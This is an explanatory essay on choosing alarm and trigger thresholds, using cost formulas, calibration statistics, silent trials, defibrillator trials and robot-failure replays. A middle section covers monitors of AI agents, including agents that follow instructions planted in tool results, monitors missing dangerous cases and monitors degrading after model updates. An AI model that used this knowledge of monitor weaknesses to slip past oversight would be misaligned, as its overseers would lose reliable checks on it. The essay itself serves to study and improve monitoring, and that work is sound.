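An alarm's budget can sensibly be based on investigators' time, since each signal uses some of it. A trigger starts the response without an investigation, so its budget has to be based on how much harm from needless responses people will tolerate. Setting that limit reopens the dispute about costs.

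### Preparing for the worst base rate

If people agree on the costs but not on the base rate, they can choose the threshold that limits the damage under the worst possible base rate. Statisticians call this the minimax rule. It follows from the expression for expected cost that Kaivanto and Steel use. With M for the miss rate, F for the false-alarm rate and p for the base rate, the avoidable cost per case in the running example is

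70pM + 10(1 − p)F.

For a given threshold, this changes in a straight line as p rises, from 10F when no case is dangerous to 70M when every case is. The worst base rate is therefore always at one end of the line. Lowering the threshold reduces M but increases F, so the highest point of the line is as low as possible when the two ends are level:

10F = 70M.

This puts the score threshold at about 0.37, where the false-alarm rate is 36% and the miss rate is 5%. The avoidable cost is then about 3.6 per case, whatever the base rate is.

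If the base rate is really 1 in 100, the minimax threshold of 0.37 leads to five times as much total harm as never responding, and the response causes almost five times as much harm as it prevents. Adopting this threshold amounts to acting as though about a third of all cases were dangerous, since that is the base rate at which it would do the least harm. It does protect against the possibility that danger is common. If half of all cases were dangerous, the threshold of 2.32 from the cost formula would lead to an average harm of 22 per case, against 3.6 for the minimax threshold. But the extra harm at a low base rate is a lot to accept for this protection if nobody seriously believes that danger is that common.

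The avoidable cost is high because the response cost is 10. If the response cost were 1, the minimax threshold would be even lower, at about −0.4, and 65% of safe cases would trigger the response. Yet at a base rate of 1 in 100, the avoidable cost would be 0.65 per case, less than the 0.79 of never responding. Responding at the slightest sign of danger is therefore a reasonable kind of caution when the response is nearly harmless, but a cautious designer also has to guard against the response when it does substantial harm.

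Even a rough upper limit on the base rate helps a great deal. If everyone accepts that at most 1 case in 50 is dangerous, that rate becomes the worst case and the minimax threshold rises to 1.97. With this threshold and a true base rate of 1 in 100, the avoidable cost is 0.58 per case, close to the minimum of 0.54. Debating the highest believable base rate is usually better than allowing for every conceivable one.

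The result also depends on applying the minimax rule to avoidable cost. If the rule were applied to total cost, the worst possibility would always be that every case is dangerous, so the rule would be to respond every time, whatever the score.

### Comparing thresholds across a range of prices

People who cannot agree on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm may still agree that the ratio lies within a certain range. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced to medicine in 2006, shows how well a test or model performs across such a range. It measures net benefit, which is the number of dangers caught minus the result of dividing the number of false alarms by the ratio. Doing nothing therefore has a net benefit of zero. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares the ratio to an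 exchange rate that converts false alarms into the same units as correct detections.

Their hypothetical example concerns men with a raised result on the PSA blood test, 10% of whom have a dangerous form of prostate cancer. A further test catches 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. Among 1,000 men, biopsying only those it flags finds 40 cancers and leads to 90 unnecessary biopsies. If finding one cancer is worth 9 unnecessary biopsies, the test has a net benefit of 40 − 90/9 = 30, and a biopsy for everyone has a net benefit of 100 − 900/9 = 0. If finding one cancer is worth 19 unnecessary biopsies, the net benefit is about 35 for the test and about 53 for a biopsy for everyone. A patient who is that worried about cancer would do better to skip the test and have the biopsy.

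A trigger that serves everyone has to use one threshold, even when people disagree about how much weight to give the harm of the protective response. The table below therefore shows the net benefit of several fixed score thresholds in the running example, measured in dangers caught per 10,000 cases.

| Score threshold | R = 3 | R = 7 | R = 15 | R = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always respond | −3,200 | −1,314 | −560 | −230 |
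| 1 | −439 | −140 | −21 | 32 |
| 1.5 | −151 | −25 | 25 | 47 |
| 2 | −25 | 18 | 35 | 42 |
| 2.32 | 4 | 23 | 31 | 34 |
| 3 | 11 | 14 | 15 | 15 |

If estimates of the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm range from 3 to 30, a threshold of 2.32 is a good compromise. It is better than doing nothing at every ratio in that range, and at a ratio of 30 it still gives about 70% of the highest attainable net benefit. If nobody defends a ratio below 7, a threshold of 2 is about as good. A threshold of 1 is worse than doing nothing unless the ratio is at least 19, and the minimax threshold of 0.37 is worse than doing nothing unless the ratio is at least 37. People can therefore reject some thresholds without first agreeing on the ratio.

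Someone still has to choose the range of thresholds. Vickers and colleagues stop at 20%, which treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because they think it unreasonable to demand a higher risk of cancer before accepting a biopsy. The curve also takes the base rate from the population under study, so it does not help when people dispute the base rate. Some researchers reduce the curve to one number. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* does this by adding up net benefit over thresholds from 5% to 50%. The total is convenient for ranking models, but a high one can hide a loss for people whose thresholds are at one end of the range.

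### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, which developed in environmental policy, is an argument for acting before the evidence is conclusive. Kaivanto and Kwon distinguish three strengths among its more than twenty definitions. Under the weak form, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The strong form, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, leaves out cost and seriousness and puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed with the activity. The super-strong form forbids the activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. Under the weak form, regulators would act at a lower probability of danger than scientists would require for a firm conclusion, and the super-strong form lowers that probability to zero.

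Kaivanto and Kwon see the weak form as a later fix for the habit of testing at a fixed 5% significance level. Suppose a study can barely distinguish harmful chemicals from harmless ones, with a separation of only 0.2. At 5% significance, it misses 93% of the harmful ones. Suppose also that a chemical has a 1 in 5 chance of being harmful, and that wrongly allowing it would be ten times as bad as wrongly banning it. The cost formula then recommends a ban once the probability of harm passes 1 in 11. The probability was already above that before the study, and a study this uninformative can hardly change it. The score threshold is about 4.5 standard deviations below the safe mean, so practically any result justifies a ban. A regulator who follows the weak form reaches the same decision without doing the calculation.

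The same arithmetic can favour doing nothing. With the costs and base rate of the running example, a study this weak would have a threshold 13 standard deviations above the safe mean, so no realistic result would justify a response. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) treats always intervening and never intervening as two ends of one model, with a range between them where the best policy is to wait and collect evidence. If people do not trust the evidence at all, its separation is effectively zero and the middle range disappears. Each side then relies on its own view of the costs and the base rate, and one side always wants to intervene while the other never does. Kaivanto, who is writing about AI regulation, concludes that the model cannot be applied to general-purpose AI systems because their uses are too open-ended for anyone to list the costs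 of each error.

The main objection to the precautionary principle is that precautions also create risks. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that in the cases that matter every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. A strong version of the principle, which forbids risky steps, therefore forbids every option and "leads in no direction at all". On this view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some of the risks and ignore the rest. Kaivanto and Kwon suggest that people do this because supporters see a new product as a deliberate act but a ban as merely keeping things as they were, and people tend to judge harm from acts more severely than harm from omissions.

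The best reply is to count the precaution's own hazards as part of the response cost. Kaivanto's example is the phase-out of CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer. Some of the substitutes proved toxic in animal tests, and many were more expensive, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. These harms occur whether or not the original fear was justified, so they belong in both C0 and C1. Including them always raises the threshold. In the running example, a hazard that added 5 to the cost of each response would raise the probability threshold from 0.125 to 0.1875. This weakens the case for precaution, but a severe enough danger still justifies it.

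This reply saves only the weak form. The super-strong form allows no trade-offs, so it treats a miss as infinitely bad, and no finite harm from the precaution can justify forgoing it. Critics of the weak form object instead that it is empty. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel looks for a version that is neither empty nor self-defeating. There may be little room for one. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2019) proves impossibility results for two plausible formulations, which show how hard it is to combine the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. The weak form adds little for someone who has already estimated the costs and probabilities. It is more useful as a correction for people who would otherwise wait for 5% significance.

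The precautionary principle may also be useful when the list of possible harms is incomplete. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, interpret it as a rule of thumb for people who know that they may face unpleasant surprises. The possibility of such surprises is a reason for caution about an unfamiliar danger, but it is equally a reason for caution about an unfamiliar response.

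## Tuning a threshold on recorded data

Cost formulas, false-alarm budgets and the minimax rule all depend on how often safe and dangerous cases reach a given score. In the running example, the two bell curves give these frequencies. In practice, engineers have to estimate them from records of past cases.

Engineers usually start with a collection of past cases, each with a score and a label of safe or dangerous. They set some of the cases aside and use the rest to choose a threshold. They may take a percentile of the safe cases' scores (the 95th gives a measured false-alarm rate of 5%), or the threshold whose errors on those cases would have done the least total harm. They then fix the threshold and measure its error rates on the cases they set aside.

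Without that last step the results look too good, because the threshold partly fits chance features of one sample. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured this effect for a common depression questionnaire. They treated 44,503 participants from 100 studies as a complete population, drew thousands of random samples from it, and picked the cutoff that performed best in each. In samples of 100 people, this overstated sensitivity, the share of depressed people the questionnaire detects, by an average of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 1.8 in samples of 1,000. Real studies of depression questionnaires tend to be small, with a median of 194 participants, about 20 of them depressed.

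A threshold that meets a false-alarm budget on recorded data may still exceed it in service. Tong, Feng and Li simulated this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), using the same two bell curves as the running example. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, with about half the cases safe, and for each set chose the lowest threshold with a measured false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true rate below 5%, because a sample percentile is about equally likely to fall above or below the true one. Their rule adds a safety margin. With 500 safe cases, it allows at most 16 (3.2%) to cross the threshold, which keeps the chance that the true rate exceeds 5% under one in twenty.

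### Running the trigger silently

Cases set aside from old records can't show what has changed since those records were made. To find out, operators can run the trigger during normal operation with the protective response disconnected. Hospitals call this a silent trial, and carmakers call it shadow mode.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. They had set its threshold to catch 90% of the kidneys that needed surgery. On cases set aside from the original records, it caught 92% and wrongly flagged 31% of the others. In the silent trial, doctors saw none of the model's predictions, so its failure affected no one's treatment. It flagged every kidney. Its AUROC, the probability that a random kidney needing surgery scores higher than a random one that doesn't, fell from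 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The main cause was a change in image file format from JPEG to PNG. Converting the new images raised the AUROC to 0.84, but the model still flagged 74% of the kidneys that did not need surgery.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a smaller fault in a program that checks an AI agent's output for signs of fabrication, such as repeated text. On its first day in shadow mode, the program raised an alarm over a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. Engineers fixed the rule that day, and the 26-day trial that followed produced no alarms. This is only modest evidence of a low false-alarm rate. A program with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm each day would still have about a 6% chance of producing none in 26 days. The trial also does not show that the program would catch a real fabrication.

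The carmaker Li Auto used shadow mode on a much larger scale. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data*, report that its new emergency-braking model ran for 10 million kilometres without control of the brakes. Experts reviewed each time the model would have braked and judged more than 100 activations justified for each false one. Because the review covered only activations, it could not count misses, and the ratio is not a false-alarm rate. After Li Auto gave the model control of the brakes, cars travelled 35% farther per accident than with the older rule-based system.

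A silent trial, in which the trigger runs but the response is disabled, can estimate how often the trigger would respond in safe and dangerous cases. It cannot measure the harm the response causes or the share of harm it prevents. For example, a silent defibrillator would record when it would have given a shock, but not whether the patient would have survived. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent running can test a diagnostic program's accuracy and speed, but cannot show that it would save pathologists any work.

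Many silent trials also measure less than they could. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles and found 75 that qualified. Nearly all of the 75 reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the program's outputs against what was true of the patients in the clinic.

### Repeated checks of one task

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applied the tuning procedure to monitors of AI agents, programs that use software tools to carry out tasks. Most of the monitors read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In the main test, AgentDojo, some tool results contained planted instructions, and the monitors had to predict whether the agent would follow them.

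One problem that Gao describes arises before any data are collected, in the choice of what to count. Suppose a monitor checks a safe task n times, with a false-alarm rate of p per check. If the checks are independent, the task passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of interrupting a safe task at least once is 23% with five checks, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise a 5% false-alarm rate per check for a monitor that runs ten checks per task and interrupts 40% of safe tasks.

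Checks of the same task are rarely independent. Suppose each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and each task has ten checks. If false alarms always occurred together, 5% of tasks would have one, and if no two ever occurred in the same task, 50% would. Measuring the rate per check more precisely does not narrow this range, so engineers have to count the whole tasks that have a false alarm, or count by whatever other unit the response harms.

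A simple way to do this is to take the highest score in each safe task and choose the threshold from those maximum scores. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, do the equivalent for a monitor that can stop a language model partway through an answer, counting a safe answer as a false alarm if any step sets off the monitor. The alternative is to divide the false-alarm budget among the checks. In the running example, dividing a 5% budget by ten leaves 0.5% per check, which raises the score threshold from 1.64 to 2.58 and cuts the share of dangers that a single check catches from 64% to 28%. For missed violations, *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves that calibrating on whole episodes likewise removes the need to divide the budget. The gain over dividing the budget depends on how closely the checks resemble each other. If they are independent, both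 methods give almost the same threshold.

Gao's results varied a great deal with the number of attempts counted per case. Each AgentDojo case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the case. At the 5% setting, a monitor based on the visible text caught 2 of 38 dangerous cases. When Gao counted one attempt per case and recalibrated the threshold, the monitor caught 5 of 14 dangerous cases.

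### How many safe cases a guarantee requires

Suppose engineers have m independent safe cases and want to be confident that the false-alarm rate is at most α. The most cautious threshold they can take from the data is the highest of the m scores. Its true false-alarm rate exceeds α only if all m scores happened to fall below the point that a share α of safe cases exceed. Each score does so with probability 1 − α, so all of them do with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this chance to at most δ, the engineers need

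(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ, or m ≥ ln(δ)/ln(1 − α).

The inequality reverses because ln(1 − α) is negative. With α and δ both at 5%, m must be at least 58.4, so certifying a 5% rate with 95% confidence takes 59 safe cases. With 59 cases, the highest score sets the threshold, so one odd case can make the trigger almost useless. With 100 safe cases, the engineers can allow one to cross the threshold.

In a second test, with agents that used business software through a web browser, Gao had only 23 independent safe cases, and certifying even a 10% false-alarm rate requires 29. The procedure therefore set no finite threshold, and the monitors never raised an alarm. Gao reported this as an abstention rather than a false-alarm rate of zero.

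Much of the 2026 work on triggers for AI systems uses a weaker guarantee called conformal risk control. Suppose that k of n safe calibration cases would set off the trigger. The method picks the most sensitive threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next case is a false alarm. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α on average over all the calibration samples that the engineers might have drawn, but the sample they did draw may give a worse threshold. With 100 safe cases and a 5% budget, the method allows four to cross the threshold, against one under the 95% guarantee. It also has a smaller minimum sample, because k cannot be less than zero:

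| False-alarm budget | Safe cases needed for 95% confidence | Safe cases needed for the average guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |

Schirmer and colleagues tested both kinds of guarantee on mathematical solutions and on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. Both kept false alarms within budget, and on the mathematical solutions the average guarantee caught more errors. The number of dangers caught depended mainly on the score. With a 30% false-alarm budget, a scoring model trained to check mathematics caught over 90% of one model's wrong solutions, while a score based on that model's own confidence caught about half.

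The usefulness of a guarantee depends on which error it limits and among which cases. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) calibrates on safe cases alone, which limits needless interventions. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phones, limits the share of all actions that are both harmful and carried out. If a user sets this limit at 1% but only one proposed action in 200 is harmful, a safeguard that blocks nothing already meets the limit, given enough calibration cases.

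### When new cases differ from old ones

All of these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. That assumption apparently failed in Gao's AgentDojo test. Gao used 100 safe cases to set thresholds for a 10% limit on false alarms, with 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate was below 8.9%. On new tasks, the main activation monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 safe cases (18.7%), and a monitor that also used the visible text did so in 15 (20.0%). If the new cases had come from the same source as the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%.

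Another of Gao's monitors, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had the opposite problem. Its AUROC was 0.922, yet at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 dangerous cases. The running example's detector has almost the same AUROC, 0.921, and catches 64% of dangers at a 5% false-alarm rate. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many with too many false alarms to be usable, so it is a poor guide to performance at a strict one. Gao also calculated the AUROC over single attempts, whereas the threshold had to allow for the highest score among up to ten safe attempts.

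The sample of 38 cases is small, two short of the minimum Gao set in advance. But a monitor that catches 10% of such cases would have only a 2% chance of missing all 38. In two other tests, monitors that combined activations with visible text caught 64% and 72% of the target cases at the 5% setting, with few false alarms, and Gao does not conclude that activation monitors are useless.

A threshold that works at first can go out of date. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that no medical prediction model stays valid indefinitely, because patients, treatments and measurements change. AI developers often cause the change themselves by updating the model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) updated models but left their monitors unchanged. Storing a model's numbers at lower precision did little damage, but further training often made the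 monitors unreliable, especially those for private information. Duan recommends rechecking monitors by default after such training.

### Rare dangers and hidden outcomes

The sample-size formula also applies to misses, but m then counts dangerous cases, which are usually much scarcer. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) gives the example of mesothelioma, a rare cancer. Certifying a 5% miss rate would require 59 patients with the disease, but the data set had only 31. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, collecting 59 dangerous cases would take about 5.9 million records.

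One way round this is to assume that the scores follow a known curve, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* does. This removes the minimum sample size, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption, which is hard to check in the tails, where thresholds usually lie. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which covers tool calls by AI agents, suggests either pooling a rare category with other high-risk ones or blocking it. Pooling assumes that the categories are alike, and blocking the whole category is a poor default when the response does harm.

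Choosing the threshold with the least total harm in the recorded data is also unreliable when dangers are rare. In the running example, a threshold of 2.32 is better than one of 2, but 1,000 records would contain on average only 1.3 dangerous cases with scores between the two. If the records contain two such cases instead of one, the lower threshold wrongly looks better.

Once a trigger is in use, recorded data can understate how often it is right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure. If doctors respond with fluids and prevent the fall, the correct prediction looks like a false alarm in the records.

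This effect can be large. In the running example, a trigger with a threshold of 2.32 responds to 37 of the 100 dangers in 10,000 cases and raises 99 false alarms. Suppose that the response completely prevents harm in 80% of those 37 dangers, and that every missed danger ends in harm. Harm then follows only about 7 of the 136 activations, so about 5% look correct, although 27% were. The trigger also appears to have caught only a tenth of all dangers. An engineer who judged the trigger by these records might switch it off, which would lead to about 30 more harms per 10,000 cases.

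*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) found a similar bias in simulations of hospital alerts. When the alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured share of dangers caught was about 40% too low in relative terms, and the share of correct alerts about 65% too low. Hospitals could get true figures by withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients, but this is hard to defend once the alerts are part of normal care. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and use that estimate to correct the figures. This worked well in their simulations, but it requires an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, and no one can test whether hidden differences between treated and untreated patients have biased that estimate.

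The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If a response injures people and the records treat any injury as proof of danger, a harmful false alarm looks like a correct activation. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a medical model can harm patients while still ranking them well by risk.

Sometimes a better definition of danger avoids both biases. After an emergency shutdown, inspectors can check for a gas leak, whether or not it would have exploded. If the label records the leak, the event still counts as dangerous even when the shutdown prevented an explosion.

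### Combining tuning with costs

Tuning to a percentile requires no costs, so it is easy to overlook that choosing the percentile is a value judgement. Tuning to the lowest recorded cost makes the costs explicit, but takes the base rate from the records. Danger is often far more common in the records than in normal operation, because engineers collect them around incidents. In the labelled data that Wang and colleagues used to train their braking model, 20% of the samples were labelled as needing braking. The threshold with the lowest cost on records like these would be too low for normal operation. The engineers who tuned their trigger at a site where danger was ten times as common had the same problem. The cost formula makes both the costs and the base rate explicit, but requires the scores to be accurate probabilities.

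The methods work better together. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) use past cases to convert the scores of two network-intrusion detectors into probabilities. They count a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the cost formula gives a threshold of 1/11, or 0.091, and they plot the recorded cost at other thresholds for comparison. They report that this approach reduced costs by orders of magnitude, but one comparison was with imaginary analysts who acted only on scores above 0.7, a very poor threshold at those costs.

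Engineers can then measure the cost-based threshold's false-alarm rate per task on new cases and compare it with the budget. In the running example, the cost-based threshold of 2.32 has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the budget were 0.1%, the threshold would have to rise to 3.09, which makes sense only if a miss is about 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The example's costs make a miss seven times as bad, so either the budget or the costs must be wrong.

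## Testing whether acting on the alarm helps

A trigger with good error rates can still do more harm than good. The direct way to check is to compare outcomes with the response against outcomes without it, or with less of it. Researchers have done this for implanted defibrillators with a randomised trial, and for robots with a simulator that can restart from the same moment many times.

### A trial of defibrillator settings

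An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator monitors the heart for fast rhythms that start in the ventricles, its main pumping chambers, and can kill within minutes. The device usually starts with pacing, a burst of painless pulses that may interrupt the rhythm, and gives a shock if pacing fails. Its score is mainly the heart rate, but a less dangerous rhythm from the upper chambers can reach the same rate. Cardiologists call treatment of such a rhythm inappropriate.

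MADIT-RIT, a trial published in 2012, tested how readily these devices should act. Its researchers randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three settings. The patients had weak hearts, but none had yet had a dangerous ventricular rhythm. The conventional setting started treatment after 2.5 seconds at 170 beats a minute, or after one second at 200. The high-rate setting did nothing below 200 and waited 2.5 seconds above it. The delayed setting waited 60 seconds between 170 and 199, 12 seconds between 200 and 249, and 2.5 seconds from 250 upwards. ACC's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial*, a summary by the American College of Cardiology, gives these results:

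| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Received inappropriate therapy | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Hazard ratio (95% interval) | | 0.21 (0.13 to 0.34) | 0.24 (0.15 to 0.40) |
| Received appropriate therapy | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Fainted | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Died | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| Hazard ratio (95% interval) | | 0.45 (0.24 to 0.85) | 0.56 (0.30 to 1.02) |

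A hazard ratio is the rate of an event in one group divided by its rate in the conventional group. Inappropriate therapy therefore occurred about a fifth as often with the high-rate setting. Fainting, the harm to expect if a device acts too late, was about equally common in all three groups, but the trial could not rule out a considerable increase. ACC's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* gives hazard ratios for fainting of 1.32 and 1.09, with intervals reaching 2.47 and 2.05.

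No test of the detector could have predicted the fall in appropriate therapy. These rhythms came from the ventricles, so such a test would have counted every treatment as correct. Yet the patients whose devices treated fewer of them did not die more often. Many of these rhythms stop by themselves. *State of the art of ICD programming* describes an earlier trial in which 34% of fast episodes in one group ended during the roughly three seconds the device needed to charge for a shock. If a rhythm would have ended harmlessly, treating it was a false alarm, even if the device identified it accurately. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* likewise argues that when a device stops a rhythm, which doctors often count as a life saved, this proves that the device works but not that the patient would have died.

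### Why fewer patients died

About 34 patients died in the conventional group and 16 in the high-rate group. Cardiologists disagree about the reason.

The difference in shocks between the groups is too small to explain the difference in deaths, even though there is evidence that shocks can weaken the heart muscle. According to ACC, 31 patients in the conventional group received an inappropriate shock, against 14 in the high-rate group, and appropriate shocks hardly differed. The high-rate group had 17 fewer patients with an inappropriate shock and 18 fewer deaths, so practically every one of those additional shocks in the conventional group would have had to be fatal.

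Pacing differed far more. Inappropriate pacing fell from 104 patients to 20, and appropriate pacing from 111 to 38. Based on this, the ACC review suggested that needless pacing may be more harmful than doctors had thought. Yet patients in the trial whose only therapy was appropriate pacing were no more likely to die than others, but the confidence interval was very wide.

A later trial, APPRAISE ATP, tested pacing directly by giving 2,595 similar patients devices that either paced once before giving a shock or went straight to the shock. ACC's *Assessment of Primary Prevention Patients Receiving an ICD* (2024) reports that over five years 15.1% died with pacing and 13.5% without, a hazard ratio of 1.15 (confidence interval 0.94 to 1.41). This result is compatible with pacing causing a small harm or none, but hardly with it doubling the death rate. The trial does not quite settle the matter,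 because by then devices waited longer before acting and so paced fewer rhythms that would have stopped anyway.

Chance probably explains part of the fall in deaths. A trial needs about 670 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of deaths from 6.6%, and MADIT-RIT had about 500. Significant effects found in trials of that size tend to be overestimates. ACC's summary calls the result "hypothesis generating". A pooled analysis of four studies of longer detection times, with nearly 5,000 patients and 305 deaths, also found fewer deaths, according to Physician's Weekly. By contrast, *Implantable cardioverter-defibrillator shock prevention does not reduce mortality* reaches the conclusion in its title after considering drugs and surgery on the heart's wiring as well as device settings. Drugs and surgery have their own hazards, so this is weaker evidence about settings than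 it seems. Together, these findings best fit a real benefit smaller than a halving.

Doctors could choose a setting without resolving the dispute, because the high-rate setting eliminated four-fifths of inappropriate therapy with no apparent harm, even if it saved nobody. Guidelines now favour high rate thresholds and long detection times for such patients, and some doctors have gone further. *Reducing Unnecessary Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Therapy With ENHANCED Programming* studied devices that wait until 60 of 80 heartbeats are fast. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices acted only above 220 beats a minute, with no deaths attributed to the setting. But the registry had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether 220 is better than 200.

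Some patients have come to harm with the recommended defibrillator settings. *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* (Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues, 2020), which revises the international advice, points out a bias in how doctors learn of such cases. A device that fails to treat a deadly rhythm leaves a detailed record, but a patient who avoids a needless shock never knows it. The update therefore gives randomised trials and large registries more weight than individual reports. The same bias pushes thresholds down for any trigger whose misses are conspicuous.

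### Replaying a robot's failures

A simulated robot can be restarted from the same moment with different responses, which is impossible with a patient's heart. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied two models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. The models made 1,562 attempts at simulated handling tasks, and 262 failed. The researchers saved the complete state of the robot and the model every eight or ten steps, then restarted from these states 128,340 times. In some restarts the robot continued as before. In others it first ran a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, may lower and release what it is holding, and backs away. A third response, stopping and starting the task afresh, needed no restarts from saved states because the loss it causes can be calculated from ordinary records.

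The comparison is valid only if a restart reproduces the original situation. In 3,000 checks, the replayed movements matched the recorded ones exactly. Using a stricter test, the researchers found an error in how restarts reproduced noisy camera images. They corrected it and reran the cases with noisy images.

OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times in the main set of tasks. By a deliberately cautious estimate, 14 of these failures included a moment from which continuing had at least an even chance of success. With the scripted recovery, 33 did. So whether a failing attempt could still succeed depended on the response as well as on the robot's situation. However, when the researchers weakened the model by adding noise to its movements, fewer failures were recoverable with the scripted recovery than by continuing (43 rather than 50 out of 51 at one noise level, and 41 rather than 51 out of 87 at a higher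 one).

### The break-even false-alarm rate

A response that can rescue some failures may still not be worth triggering, because false alarms interrupt attempts that were going well. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derive the false-alarm rate at which stopping and resetting is no better or worse than never intervening.

As before, p is the base rate (here the share of attempts that fail), H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. One reset is a loss of 1, and each step of an attempt is a loss of c. A failing attempt runs for T steps if left alone, so stopping it when the alarm comes at step t avoids a loss of c(T − t). The reset adds no loss in this case, because a failed attempt ends in a reset anyway.

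A false alarm costs a reset that nobody needed, plus the cost of completing the task from a fresh start, which is C on average when nobody intervenes. It also saves the s steps that the interrupted attempt still had to run. The total is 1 + C − cs. The trigger breaks even when its savings equal its waste:

pH × c(T − t) = (1 − p)F × (1 + C − cs).

Solving for F gives the break-even false-alarm rate,

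F* = [p/(1 − p)] × H × c(T − t) / (1 + C − cs).

The researchers counted a typical successful attempt as a tenth of a reset, so c is about 0.001. One of their monitors raises an alarm when the arm has made no progress for some time. With OpenVLA-OFT it detected 88% of failures, but only at step 133 of 220 on average, so each detection saved 87 steps, or 0.09 resets. Each false alarm did as much harm as 1.24 resets, which offset the savings from about 14 detections. False alarms also had more chances to occur, because six attempts succeeded for every one that failed.

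| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fail | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures detected | 88% | 52% |
| Average step of the alarm in a failure | 133 | 129 |
| Break-even rate, perfect and instant detector | 2.8–3.3% | 2.0–2.4% |
| Break-even rate, real monitor | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

Over 1,000 attempts with OpenVLA-OFT, this monitor would save about 11 resets by ending failures early and waste about 78 on false alarms. The researchers had tuned its threshold to a 5% false-alarm rate on other cases. Its rate was higher on new ones, but even at 5% it would have wasted more resets than it saved. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would waste more than it saved if its false-alarm rate exceeded about 3%, because letting a failed attempt run to the end wastes less than a quarter of a reset.

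The same calculation applies to any trigger with known harms. The last fraction in the formula is the net gain from a correct activation divided by the harm of a false alarm, which is 7 in the running example. With a base rate of 1 in 100, a threshold of 1 has a break-even false-alarm rate of 5.9% but an actual rate of 16%, so using this threshold is worse than having no trigger. At the best threshold, 2.32, the break-even rate is 2.6% and the actual rate is 1%. For a detector that caught every real case, the break-even rate would be 7.1%.

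### Good detectors that were not worth acting on

By the usual measures the robot monitors looked good. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied five measures of detection and timing to 15 combinations of monitor and test set, and 61 of the 75 verdicts favoured the monitor. When they compared the cost of acting on its alarms with the cost of never intervening, none of the 15 was clearly cheaper. (The measures and test sets overlap, so these counts are not 75 and 15 independent tests.)

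This is partly because every failure ended at the 220-step time limit. A score that only counted elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. When the researchers considered only the early part of each attempt, the no-progress monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

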